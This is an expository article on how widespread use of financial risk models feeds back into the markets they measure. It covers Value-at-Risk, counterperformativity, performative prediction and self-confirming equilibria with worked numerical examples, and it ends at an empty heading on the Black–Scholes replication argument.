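# How the widespread use of a risk model can make the model wrong

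## How a model can change what it measures

A risk model is a set of equations that estimates future losses from past data. Banks use such models to limit how much their traders may hold, lenders use them to set interest rates, and dealers use them to price financial contracts. When enough people act on the estimates, they change the prices and default rates that will be used to make the next estimates. Sociologists use the term performativity for the effect of a model's use on the thing it describes. Economists who study the same feedback in markets use the term endogenous risk for risk that market participants create by their own reactions, as opposed to shocks from outside.

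### One turn of the loop

Suppose that in the summer of 1998 a bank holds $100 million of shares. Its risk managers use several calm years of daily prices to measure volatility, the standard deviation of returns. They get 16% a year, or about 1% a day, since volatility grows with the square root of time and a year has roughly 250 trading days. Setting a model's parameters to fit observed data or prices is called calibration.

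The managers then assume that daily returns follow a bell curve and calculate the bank's Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should have only a small, specified probability of exceeding over a given period. On a bell curve, one outcome in a hundred lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. The one-day VaR at the 99% level is therefore about $2.3 million, and the bank should lose more than that on two or three days a year. Management makes this figure the limit, and the traders take as much risk as it allows.

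In August Russia defaults. The economist Jón Daníelsson reports in *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2001) that the volatility of some assets went from 16 to 40 in that crisis, and that many institutions breached their risk limits. Most of them used similar models, often under similar regulatory constraints. In the example, the VaR of the bank's unchanged holding is now $5.8 million, and the bank has to sell $60 million of its $100 million to get back under the limit. One bank selling this much hardly moves prices, but if most large banks do it in the same week, their sales push prices down further and buyers withdraw. The price record now contains larger daily moves, which the model treats as news about the shares even though they came from the banks' own selling. The next calibration therefore gives a higher volatility, and the limits bind again.

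Leverage, the ratio of a bank's assets to its own capital, speeds this up. A bank that bought its $100 million of shares with $5 million of its own money and $95 million it borrowed has a leverage of 20. A 1% fall in prices costs it a fifth of its capital, so it can't wait to see whether prices recover.

Daníelsson argues that risk managers treat the market as a meteorologist treats the weather, as something they can forecast but not influence. The orders of everyone who follows a risk model are part of the data-generating process, which is whatever actually produces the data. A model that leaves those orders out is misspecified, meaning that it assumes a different process from the real one. He grants that the omission does little harm in calm periods, or when few people use such models. But before the crisis, the bank's model reported a risk of $2.3 million. This was its perceived risk,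 and its actual risk included the chance that everyone else with a similar figure would sell at the same time.

Much of the research on this loop concerns options. An option gives its holder the right to buy an asset (a call) or sell it (a put) at a fixed price, on or up to a given date. If a share trades at $35, a put at $30 limits the owner's loss to $5 plus the cost of the put. Hedging means trading one asset to offset the risk of holding another. A dealer who has sold that put can hedge by selling some of the shares. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the standard pricing formula in 1973. A trader can look up all of its inputs more or less directly except the share's volatility. Traders therefore also run the formula backwards, using an option's market price to find the volatility that would produce it, which is called the implied volatility.

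### When use confirms a model and when it undermines one

Sometimes people act on a forecast and their actions make it come true. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, illustrated this with the fictional Last National Bank, which is solvent in 1932 when a rumour of insolvency reaches its depositors. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton called the result a "reign of error", in which whoever spread the rumour can cite the failure as proof.

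A self-fulfilling model is one whose use makes outcomes more like its predictions. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) gives two conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy. The belief must cause behaviour that makes it true, and at least some of the people involved must mistake the belief for a reflection of how things already stood. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but Biggs does not count this convention because none of them is confused about why they do it. Biggs also asks whether the outcome would change if the belief did. A teacher who thinks a pupil is gifted may teach that pupil better, and the pupil then does well. If the pupil would have done just as well under a teacher who expected little, the belief only reflected the pupil's talent. Risk managers meet the second condition when they find that a self-fulfilling model's forecasts agree with outcomes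 and conclude that the model describes the market.

Using a model can also destroy the conditions it assumes. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie calls this counterperformativity. MacKenzie and Bamford (2018), in the *New Left Review*, insist that the term covers only cases in which the use of the model itself creates the events that contradict it. A flaw in the model does not qualify, nor does a mere mismatch with the market, since markets seldom behave as even the best model assumes.

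The use of a risk model can make one of its claims true and another false. If Daníelsson's account of 1998 is right, banks raised their volatility estimates and sold assets in response, which helped produce the volatility they were now forecasting. On this account, the same sales also violated the model's assumption that prices move independently of what risk managers do.

The Black–Scholes formula seems to have gone through both phases. The theory treats volatility as a property of the share, so all options on one share should have the same implied volatility. Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions to find two options on a share with different implied volatilities, buy the cheaper and sell the more expensive. Such trading brings implied volatilities closer together, and early statistical tests found roughly the pattern the theory required. Later, investors used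 the same theory to imitate put options by selling as prices fell, and their sales may have deepened the crash of October 1987. Since then, implied volatilities have differed across options on the same asset. MacKenzie and Bamford suggest, as a hypothesis, that trading with Black's sheets helped produce the early test results. They are also cautious about attributing the fall in option prices towards the formula's values to its use, because the first organised options exchange opened in the year the formula appeared, and competition there could have lowered prices by itself.

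Neither outcome is the same as ordinary model error, or as a change in the world that the model had no part in. Invented figures make the difference exact. Let a model forecast a volatility of 16%:

| | Volatility if everyone ignores the model | Volatility once many act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling model | 24% | 16% |
| Counterperformativity | 16% | 40% |
| Ordinary model error | 24% | 24% |
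| Change from outside | 16%, then 40% after a war | 16%, then 40% after a war |

Once a model is in wide use, nobody can observe the middle column. The record then looks the same whether the model is self-fulfilling or correct, and it can look the same whether counterperformativity or a war made the model wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the subject in machine learning, separate these causes by definition. They accept that data shift over time for many reasons, but their theory covers only the shifts caused by using the model.

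Ordinary error can be large even without feedback. Daníelsson compared one-day VaR forecasts with actual losses through the 1990s for shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, with about 2,500 forecasts for each series. He divided the number of days on which the loss exceeded the VaR by the number the model predicted, so a perfect model would score 1. A standard model with bell-shaped returns scored between 0.37 and 2.18. Returns with more extreme values than a bell curve predicts would produce the high scores even if nobody had traded on VaR. But the test can't rule out feedback, because banks were adopting these models during that period.

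### From Morgenstern to Daníelsson

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because a forecast with enough authority to matter would change what people did, and so change the outcome. One of his examples was Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty by train. Any prediction of where Holmes will get off gives him a reason to get off somewhere else. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that traffic forecasts have the same problem, because drivers crowd onto the road that the forecast shows as empty. Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong, however. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast stays correct after publication.

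Merton, writing twenty years after Morgenstern, was interested in the opposite case and mentioned the "suicidal prophecy", which defeats itself, only in a footnote. His main application was racial prejudice, which is closer to a calibrated model than the bank example is, because the belief rests on data. White trade unionists excluded Black workers on the ground that Black workers broke strikes. The observation was often accurate, but workers whom the unions kept out had few other jobs open to them, and where unions admitted them the strikebreaking virtually disappeared. Biggs questions Merton's racial examples. If hatred and fear drove the discrimination and the belief was only an excuse, changing the belief would have changed nothing, and the case fails his check.

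In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, brought a related argument against the large statistical models that governments consulted on policy. Such a model has the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t),$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ stands for policy and other outside influences, $\varepsilon$ for random shocks, and $\theta$ for fixed numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare policies, the economist feeds in different values of $x$ and reads off $y$. Lucas objected that $\theta$ summarises the decisions of people who held certain expectations about $x$. If the government changes the rule by which it sets $x$, those people will decide differently, and $\theta$ will move.

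His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In simplified notation,

$$y_t = \bar{y}_t + a(\pi_t - \pi^e),$$

where $\bar{y}_t$ is the trend of output, $\pi_t$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation that people expect. Let $a$ be 0.5 and let people expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is then 1% above trend, and an economist who fits a line to such years finds a stable bargain: half a percent of output for each extra point of inflation. A government that takes up the bargain and runs inflation at 4% for good will gain output only until people expect 4%. The slope moves as well. Sellers produce more when they take a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own goods, and if policy makes the general price level more variable, they learn to discount such rises and $a$ shrinks.

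Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". He accepted that the models forecast well over short periods but argued that this was no evidence that they were useful for choosing policy. He attributed some of the drift in the parameters to changes in technology rather than to people's reactions. The people in his argument respond to the policy and don't need to know about the model. But because the policymaker used the model to choose the policy, the model indirectly affects the behavior it describes.

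Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, had made the point more briefly at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had been setting targets for measures of the money supply because these had moved predictably with the rest of the economy. Any such regularity, Goodhart said, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a recollection that a central banking blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line. His evidence was that, although the oil shock and property bust of 1973–74 could have been expected to weaken many statistical relationships, the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had picked as targets. Goodhart (2006) later asked in earnest whether the law could explain inflation in the euro area.

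Daníelsson applied Goodhart's law to finance. His version drops Goodhart's qualifier "tend to" and adds a corollary: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." He supports it with theoretical models and two episodes, 1998 and 1987, though he claims only "some evidence" that common rules amplified the 1998 crisis. By his account, regulation played no direct part in 1987, when similar models and similar incentives were enough. The corollary is therefore really about the widespread use of a model, which regulation is one way to bring about.

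### The vocabulary of performativity

The philosopher J. L. Austin introduced the word "performative" in the 1950s for utterances that carry out an act rather than report one, such as "I do" at a wedding. The sociologist Michel Callon applied it to economics in 1998. As MacKenzie (2006) uses the word in *Is Economics Performative?*, to call economics performative is to claim that it does things as well as describing them.

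MacKenzie distinguishes several kinds of performativity. It is generic when people in the economy use a piece of economics at all, as when a trader looks up an option's value on a price sheet. It is effective when that use affects what happens, for instance how much people trade. It is Barnesian, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, when the use makes economic processes more like the theory's depiction of them, as happens with a self-fulfilling model. In counterperformativity, the use makes those processes less like the depiction.

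Philosophers have objected to borrowing Austin's term. Uskali Mäki pointed out that saying "I bet you sixpence" is itself a bet, whereas publishing an option formula is not trading by it and at most causes people to trade differently. MacKenzie and Bamford agree that they are studying causes and effects. Ortmann, in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?*, replies to Mäki that Austin's scheme has room for the effects of utterances, but criticizes the grades of performativity for a different reason. If traders take part in the market, they can't adopt a new model without changing the market at least a little, so generic and effective performativity are hard to distinguish. Ortmann would keep "generic" for any effect on the world and use "reflexive" for effects that make a claim more or less true by changing what the claim is about.

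The word "performativity" is now used far beyond research on option trading. In *The modes of performativity*, Unal, Polillo and colleagues (2025), including MacKenzie, found 6,741 works that use it, in fields from gender studies to geography. They define it as any act of describing that affects devices, people, networks or other descriptions, which is too broad to be of much help with risk models. A bank needs to know whether using a model pushes outcomes towards the forecast or away from it, and MacKenzie's older contrast between Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity separates those two cases.

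### Three mechanisms of counterperformativity

MacKenzie and Bamford describe three ways in which using a model can undermine it, and they expect others to add to the list. One is hedging. An option's delta is the change in its price when the share price moves by a dollar, and it determines the size of the hedge. Its gamma is the rate at which delta changes. Someone who imitates a put on 1,000 shares might need to have sold 200 shares when the price is $35 and 500 when it is $30, so they have to sell 300 more as the price falls. Traders speak of a "gamma trap" when hedging forces them to sell more and more as the price falls, or to buy more and more as it rises. If the hedgers are large enough, their trades produce price moves that are nearly impossible according to the model behind the hedge. The crash of 1987 is MacKenzie and Bamford's main example.

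Another mechanism is gaming, which can happen only when a model's results affect what people are allowed to do. Before the crisis of 2007–08, the credit-rating agencies let the banks that packaged mortgages and other debts into securities download the rating models as software. The banks could then search for the highest-yielding package that still earned the rating they wanted. Because yield rises with risk, this amounted to searching for the riskiest package that would pass. The ratings stayed broadly stable while the quality of the debts behind them fell. For securities built from subprime mortgages, actual default rates were around a hundred times those that the agency Standard & Poor's had assumed in its 2006 model, although the assumptions had been defensible on past experience. Gaming alone does not explain the gap, because the housing bubble burst in the same years and would have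 raised defaults in honestly assembled packages too.

In the third case the effect is deliberate, because people adopt a model hoping that its use will prevent the conditions it describes. The Options Clearing Corporation stands between buyer and seller in every exchange-traded option in the United States, and it protects itself by collecting deposits, called margin, whose size depends on a risk model. With a bell-curve model, one extreme day sharply raises the estimated volatility. If 99 days with moves of 1% are followed by one day with a move of 20%, the estimated daily volatility over the 100 days rises from 1% to 2.2%, and a margin requirement proportional to it more than doubles overnight. Traders may sell to raise that money, adding to the turmoil.

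The corporation therefore switched to a family of distributions that the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had championed in the 1960s, in which extreme moves are fairly common. A parameter called alpha sets how common they are. An alpha of 2 gives the bell curve, and lower values give more extremes. The corporation's statisticians settled on about 1.65. Because such a distribution already allows for extreme days, one of them hardly changes the estimates or the margin calls. MacKenzie learned of this from fieldwork in Chicago in 1999 and 2000, and an interviewee who had worked at the corporation described the feedback it feared. This is good evidence of what the corporation intended, but it does not measure how much calmer the market became.

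## When a model in use confirms itself

To show that a published forecast can still come true, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, who studied prices, and Simon, who studied elections, start from the difference between a private forecast, which nobody else sees, and a public one. Write $P$ for the public forecast and $R(P)$ for the outcome that follows its publication. A correct public forecast is then a number $P^*$ with

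$$R(P^*) = P^*.$$

Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll, but some supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so the candidate's share falls by half a point for every point the forecast is above 50. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60, the candidate gets 55. A forecast of 56.7 would be correct, because it would lower the candidate's share by 3.3 points. If voters instead move to the leader at the same rate, publishing 60 produces 65, and the correct forecast is 70.

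Simon's argument that such a number exists can be shown on a square graph, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 100%. The curve $R$ runs from the left edge to the right edge, and forecasts come true where it meets the diagonal. If the outcome stays between 0 and 100% and doesn't jump as the forecast changes, the curve can't cross the square without meeting the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to several variables at once.

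A forecaster can know that $P^*$ exists without knowing its value. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that finding it requires knowing the whole function $R$, including how far the public believes the forecast, and that every degree of belief gives a different $P^*$. If only half the stay-at-home voters believe the poll, the correct forecast in the example moves from 56.7 to 58. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist in a general model of markets under uncertainty, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This holds even when the economy is otherwise well-behaved.

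In Palacio-Vera's model, some people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, while others do what they expect everyone else to do, like depositors in a bank run. If everyone behaves like the depositors and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even where a correct private one was impossible. Traders who sell because they expect others to sell resemble the depositors.

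### Retraining until nothing changes

Few users of risk models try to solve for $P^*$. They refit the model when it starts to go wrong, and Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out where that habit leads. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters. The distribution map $D(\theta)$ gives the data that result when people use the model with those parameters, and the loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the penalty for the model's error on a data point $z$. Ordinary statistics looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on fixed data. Here the data depend on $\theta$ as well, and the average loss after release is the performative risk:

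$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Retraining does something simpler. It takes the data that the last model produced and finds the best fit to them:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A stable point is a $\theta$ that this step leaves unchanged. A performative optimum is a $\theta$ with the lowest performative risk, and in general the two differ.

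Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on a feature $x$, equal to 1 or −1, and on the forecast itself. The model forecasts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$. Here $\mu$ is the real influence of the feature and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feedback. Raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true probability of heads by $\varepsilon$ percentage points.

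Let $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both be 0.2. An analyst who studies the coin before anyone acts on forecasts finds $\theta = 0.2$, or heads 70% of the time when $x = 1$. Releasing that forecast raises the frequency to 74%. Retraining gives $\theta = 0.24$, which raises it to 74.8%, and further retraining converges to $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$. With squared error as the loss, the performative risk is $\tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, about 0.33.

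| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when x = 1 | Frequency once in use | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to data from before release | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable point | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimum | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Only the stable model predicts the frequency correctly. The optimal model exaggerates but still has the lowest error, because an extreme forecast makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict than a fair one. A reader commenting on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on an AI safety research forum, gives the same explanation, that a forecaster gains both by being accurate and by making the outcome more predictable.

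Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two gains learning and steering. In the coin example, moving from the stable model to the optimum worsens the fit to current data by 0.007 but changes the data in a way that lowers the error by 0.011. Similarly, if a lender judged its credit model on accuracy alone, the model could score better when high interest rates made borrowers who might have repaid almost certain to default.

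Retraining reaches a stable point when the data respond weakly enough. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map $\varepsilon$-sensitive if moving the parameters by a distance $d$ moves the data by at most $\varepsilon d$. They measure the movement by how much probability has to travel, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Let $\gamma$ be the minimum curvature of the loss, which determines how firmly the data pin down the best parameters, and let $L$ be a cap on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or parameters change. Retraining then converges to a single stable point if

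$$\varepsilon\,\frac{L}{\gamma} < 1,$$

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most that number. At 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth. For squared error on a single number $L$ equals $\gamma$, so the feedback strength only has to stay below 1. Curvature matters more here than in ordinary statistics. With a loss that is a straight line in $\theta$, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which even the faintest feedback makes retraining flip between two extremes for ever.

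Some models have no stable point. Suppose a regulator rescues a bank whenever its forecast probability of failure is at least one half. The rescue always works, and without it the bank always fails. If the forecast is 1, the regulator rescues the bank, it survives, and retraining changes the forecast to 0. The regulator then does nothing, the bank fails, and retraining changes the forecast back to 1. Simon's argument assumes that the outcome doesn't jump as the forecast changes, but here it jumps at one half. The same can happen wherever someone acts on a cutoff.

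Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the problem by using several models in turn. They prove that a random mixture of the models is stable if a no-regret algorithm produced them. The average loss of such an algorithm ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Their proof needs no assumption about how people respond. Using a mixture also avoids the difficulty of finding a single stable model, which Anagnostides and colleagues found can be as hard, under strong feedback, as computing an equilibrium of an arbitrary game. But this kind of stability can be of little use. If the regulator's analysts refit on all past data, not just the latest, their forecasts settle just above and just below one half. No fixed forecast would have done better on all the data combined, although each bank's outcome was certain as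 soon as the analysts published.

These results are theorems that assume how people respond to a model. Perdomo and colleagues run a simulation on a real credit-scoring dataset, but they generate the applicants' reactions from a formula, so the simulation can't show how strongly real borrowers react.

### How feedback strength sets the level

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reduces the loop to one line. If $h$ is the forecast in use, the average outcome for a case with features $X$ is

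$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \alpha f^*(X) + \beta h(X).$$

The stable signal $f^*$ is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, $\alpha$ is its weight, and $\beta$ is the feedback strength. Retraining with squared error replaces $h$ by the right-hand side. The forecast stops changing when $h = \alpha f^* + \beta h$, which gives the stable point

$$h = \frac{\alpha f^*}{1-\beta}.$$

The coin was a special case, with $\mu$ in place of $\alpha f^*$ and $\varepsilon$ in place of $\beta$. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by $\beta$, so retraining converges when $\beta$ lies between −1 and 1.

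Suppose a share would have a volatility of 10% a year if nobody acted on volatility forecasts, so that $\alpha f^*$ is 10. The first model correctly forecasts 10, and its users then begin to trade on the forecast.

| Feedback strength β | Successive forecasts | Stable point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, … | 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, … | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25, … | −20, and retraining moves away from it |

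In the first row, each extra point of forecast volatility leads users to trade in ways that add half a point of real volatility. In the second row, their reactions calm the market, and the forecasts land alternately above and below their final level before they settle. In both cases, releasing a correct forecast makes it wrong, and retraining then makes it correct again at a different level of volatility.

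At $\beta = 1$ there is no stable point, and the forecast rises by 10 every round. Above 1 the formula gives a negative volatility, which is meaningless. No real market could follow the third row for long, because sellers run out of shares to sell. The response must therefore flatten out somewhere. If it does so without a jump, then by Simon's argument there must be a stable point at some high level, though the straight-line formula can't be used to find it.

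Hardt's basic model treats $\beta$ as a fixed number. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) considers a forecaster who knows how strongly a policymaker reacts on average but not how strongly they will react this time. To minimize expected squared error, a forecaster who understands the loop should then publish a biased forecast. Suppose $\beta$ averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. A forecast of 20 is right on average, but its average squared error is 25 because a higher forecast makes the outcome more uncertain. A forecast of 16 leads to an average outcome of 18, so it is 2 points too low on average, but its average squared error is only 20.

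### Adoption

The strength of the feedback depends on how many people use the model. Suppose, for illustration, that $\beta$ is 0.8 times the share of the market that uses it. With $\alpha f^*$ still at 10, the stable forecast is 10.9 when 10% of the market uses the model, 16.7 at 50% and 50 at 100%. The first half of the market to adopt the model adds less than 7 points of volatility, while the second half adds more than 33. An early study could therefore correctly find that the model had little effect on volatility, even if the effect became large as more of the market adopted it.

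Convergence also slows as adoption rises. One retraining removes 92% of the remaining gap at 10% adoption, but only 20% at full adoption. The forecasts at full adoption run 10, 18, 24.4, 29.5, and reach about 46 after ten retrainings. Outcomes exceed the forecast throughout, so the risk managers keep revising it upwards. To them, the world seems to be getting more dangerous and their model seems to be gradually catching up.

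The proportionality between $\beta$ and adoption and the figure of 0.8 are both assumptions. The steepening comes from the $1-\beta$ in the denominator and would occur with any nearly linear response.

### What regularization does

Hardt's main result concerns feedback too strong for plain retraining. Statisticians often add a penalty on large predictions to the loss, a technique called regularization, usually to stop a model from fitting noise. With a penalty of $\delta h^2$ on top of the squared error, each retraining divides the new forecast by $1+\delta$, and the sequence converges to

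$$\frac{\alpha f^*}{1+\delta-\beta}$$

whenever $\beta$ is smaller in size than $1+\delta$. A large enough penalty therefore tames feedback of any strength.

The penalty doesn't make the forecasts right. With $\beta = 1.5$ and $\delta = 1$, the forecasts now settle at 20, but a forecast of 20 produces an outcome of 10 + 30 = 40. Raising $\delta$ to 3 brings the forecast down to 4 and the outcome to 16. The penalty stabilises the loop by holding forecasts below the actual outcomes, and it lowers the actual risk only because people react to a lower forecast. Hardt argues that the ranking is still preserved, because a share with twice the stable signal gets twice the forecast. If clicks on a website depend 90% on the site's own display order and 10% on quality, suitably regularized retraining still ends up ranking by quality.

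That may be enough for recommending videos, but a risk limit in dollars depends on the level of the forecast. Even the ranking is guaranteed only if $\beta$ is the same for everything the model covers, as Hardt's extension to varying feedback shows. Suppose share A has a stable signal of 10 and a $\beta$ of 0.2, while share B, which users of the model trade more heavily, has a signal of 8 and a $\beta$ of 0.6. The stable forecasts are 12.5 for A and 20 for B, which is the wrong order. With $\delta = 1$ they are 5.6 and 5.7, still in the wrong order. Hardt's reassurance about rankings therefore applies only partly to risk models, because the assets that model users crowd into are likely to have the strongest feedback.

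### Why a stable model passes its tests

A backtest compares a model's past forecasts with what happened afterwards. Suppose the volatility model with $\beta = 0.5$ has reached its stable point. It forecasts 20% and volatility averages 20%, so a backtest should find no systematic error, however much data it covers. Yet if everyone stopped using the model, volatility would return to 10%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. The stable model is the best fit to the data that its own use produced, and those data contain no information about how any other model would perform if released.

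The arithmetic behind this is short. The backtest supplies one equation,

$$20 = \alpha f^* + 20\beta,$$

with two unknowns. A stable signal of 20 with no feedback satisfies it. So does a signal of 10 with $\beta = 0.5$, and so does a signal of 2 with $\beta = 0.9$. Ten more years at the same forecast repeat the same equation. Two successive retrainings that move the forecast would be enough to estimate $\beta$ in Hardt's model, but at the stable point the forecast no longer moves. Limits based on Value-at-Risk have a fixed point of the same kind, where the risk that banks perceive matches the price moves that their own trading creates.

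The gap matters when a bank decides whether to keep the model. If the bank treats the 20% volatility as a property of the shares, it will conclude that dropping the model would reduce its protection but leave volatility unchanged. That conclusion is false, even though it is consistent with every test the bank has run.

### Learning from data that one's own choices produce

Game theorists reached a similar idea, the self-confirming equilibrium, by asking what people can learn from experience. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as one in which each player's strategy is the best response to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens but may be wrong about situations that never arise. Since players never see anything that contradicts their beliefs, they have no reason to change.

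*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an invented example. Two countries can either grant monopolies to foreign investors or make them compete, and an investor has two units of capital to place. Each unit yields a total benefit of 3 under monopoly and 4 under competition. Both countries normally grant monopolies on the advice of an international agency. Occasionally one government refuses, and the investor puts both units in the other country. The agency's economists therefore see a benefit of at least 3 wherever there is a monopoly and zero wherever there isn't, so they advise every country to keep granting them. If both countries refused at once, the investor would still invest and each country would get 4, but the economists never see that happen.

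A bank that wants to test a widely used risk model by dropping it faces the same difficulty, because the test accurately measures only the effect of that bank's own use of the model. In the adoption example, with a hundred banks of equal size, the stable volatility would fall from 50 to 48 if one bank dropped the model. If all hundred dropped it, the stable volatility would fall to 10.

Fudenberg and Levine contrast this with the kind of error Lucas described. Suppose a ruler takes a high share of the harvest only in wartime, and an adviser notices that high taxes bring in more. The ruler makes the high tax permanent, the peasants eat their seed corn instead of planting it, and revenue falls to zero. Acting on the false belief exposed it. A false belief that keeps people from trying something can last much longer, because only experiments will reveal the mistake, and impatient people don't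 experiment. But Fudenberg and Levine find that when decision-makers are patient, the Lucas kind of error can do more damage, even though it is exposed sooner.

In a self-confirming equilibrium people may simply lack data. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, deal with people whose model is misspecified whatever its parameters. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the frequency with which a person takes action $x$, $Q(y \mid x)$ the true probability of the consequence $y$, and $Q_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability under their model. The misfit of the model is

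$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\; \mathbb{E}_{Q(\cdot \mid x)}\!\left[\ln \frac{Q(Y \mid x)}{Q_\theta(Y \mid x)}\right],$$

a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium the person acts optimally given their beliefs, and those beliefs contain only parameters that minimise $K$. The weights $\sigma(x)$ close the loop, because a person's own behaviour determines which errors count. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, and the model dictates a single action, this is the same condition as a stable point.

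One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples returns to inflation and unemployment. Unemployment really depends on surprise inflation:

$$U = u^* - \lambda(e - e^{P}) + \text{noise},$$

where $e$ is inflation and $e^P$ is what the public expects. The government overlooks expectations and fits $U = \theta_1 - \theta_2 e$. It wants to keep $U^2 + e^2$ low, and the public correctly anticipates its policy. Let $u^*$ be 5%, let $\lambda$ be 0.5, and let the random shocks to inflation and unemployment be independent. If the government aims for 2.5% inflation, the data trace out the line $U = 6.25 - 0.5e$. Given that line, the best target is 2.5%. Every forecast of unemployment from the line is correct on average, including in years when inflation misses the target.

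The line also implies that ending inflation would raise unemployment to 6.25%, but unemployment would stay at 5% once people expected stable prices. The government therefore accepts 2.5% inflation without any benefit. The online economics course QuantEcon covers a closely related model in *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, where the government fits its possibly wrong curve by least squares and the data are consistent with it.

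Bad inferences can survive even where people's actions have no effect. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises or criticises a student after one performance and watches the next. The performances vary purely by chance, and poor ones tend to precede better ones because most performances are better than a poor one. If the instructor criticises every below-average performance, the next one is better by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and praise precedes a fall of the same size. The instructor's model leaves out regression to the mean, so the instructor credits the criticism with the improvement. The instructor becomes too harsh as a result, and more data only make the false estimate of criticism's effect more precise.

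Esponda and Pouzo prove that if people with such models update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The theorem doesn't establish that behaviour will settle. The learners in the proof believe that their environment is stationary, the same assumption that Daníelsson criticised risk managers for making.

In their example of a monopolist, the firm's model instead leads it to change its price and then change back. The firm can charge 2 or 10, and it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, apart from random variation. It believes demand is a straight line, but it considers only lines flatter than the true one. If it always charges 2, a line with slope −3 fits its sales perfectly and implies that it would sell 10 units at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68. So the firm raises its price, sells 2 units and earns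 20. Data from the high price alone make the low price look better, so it switches back.

In the only equilibrium, the firm charges 2 in 35 cases out of 36 and 10 in the other. Its best line then predicts average sales of 33.3 at the lower price and 6.7 at the higher one, while the true averages are 34 and 2. Refitting within the range of lines the firm considers won't remove these errors. Unlike the government's mistake, this one could be caught by a backtest, provided someone looked at the rare cases where the firm charged 10.

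## How option prices came to fit the Black–Scholes formula

The Black–Scholes formula needs five numbers: the share price $S$, the strike price $K$ at which the option's holder may buy or sell, the time $T$ until the option expires, the interest rate $r$, and the share's volatility $\sigma$. It gives back the option's price. For a call on a share that pays no dividends,

$$C = S\,N(d_1) - K e^{-rT} N(d_2),$$

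$$d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r + \sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T},$$

where $N(d)$ is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of $d$. Take a share at $100 and a three-month call with a strike of $100, and let the interest rate be zero to keep the arithmetic short. At a volatility of 20% the formula gives $3.99, and at 40% it gives $7.97. It doesn't ask whether the share is likely to go up, which looks odd, since a call pays only if it does.

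### The replication argument

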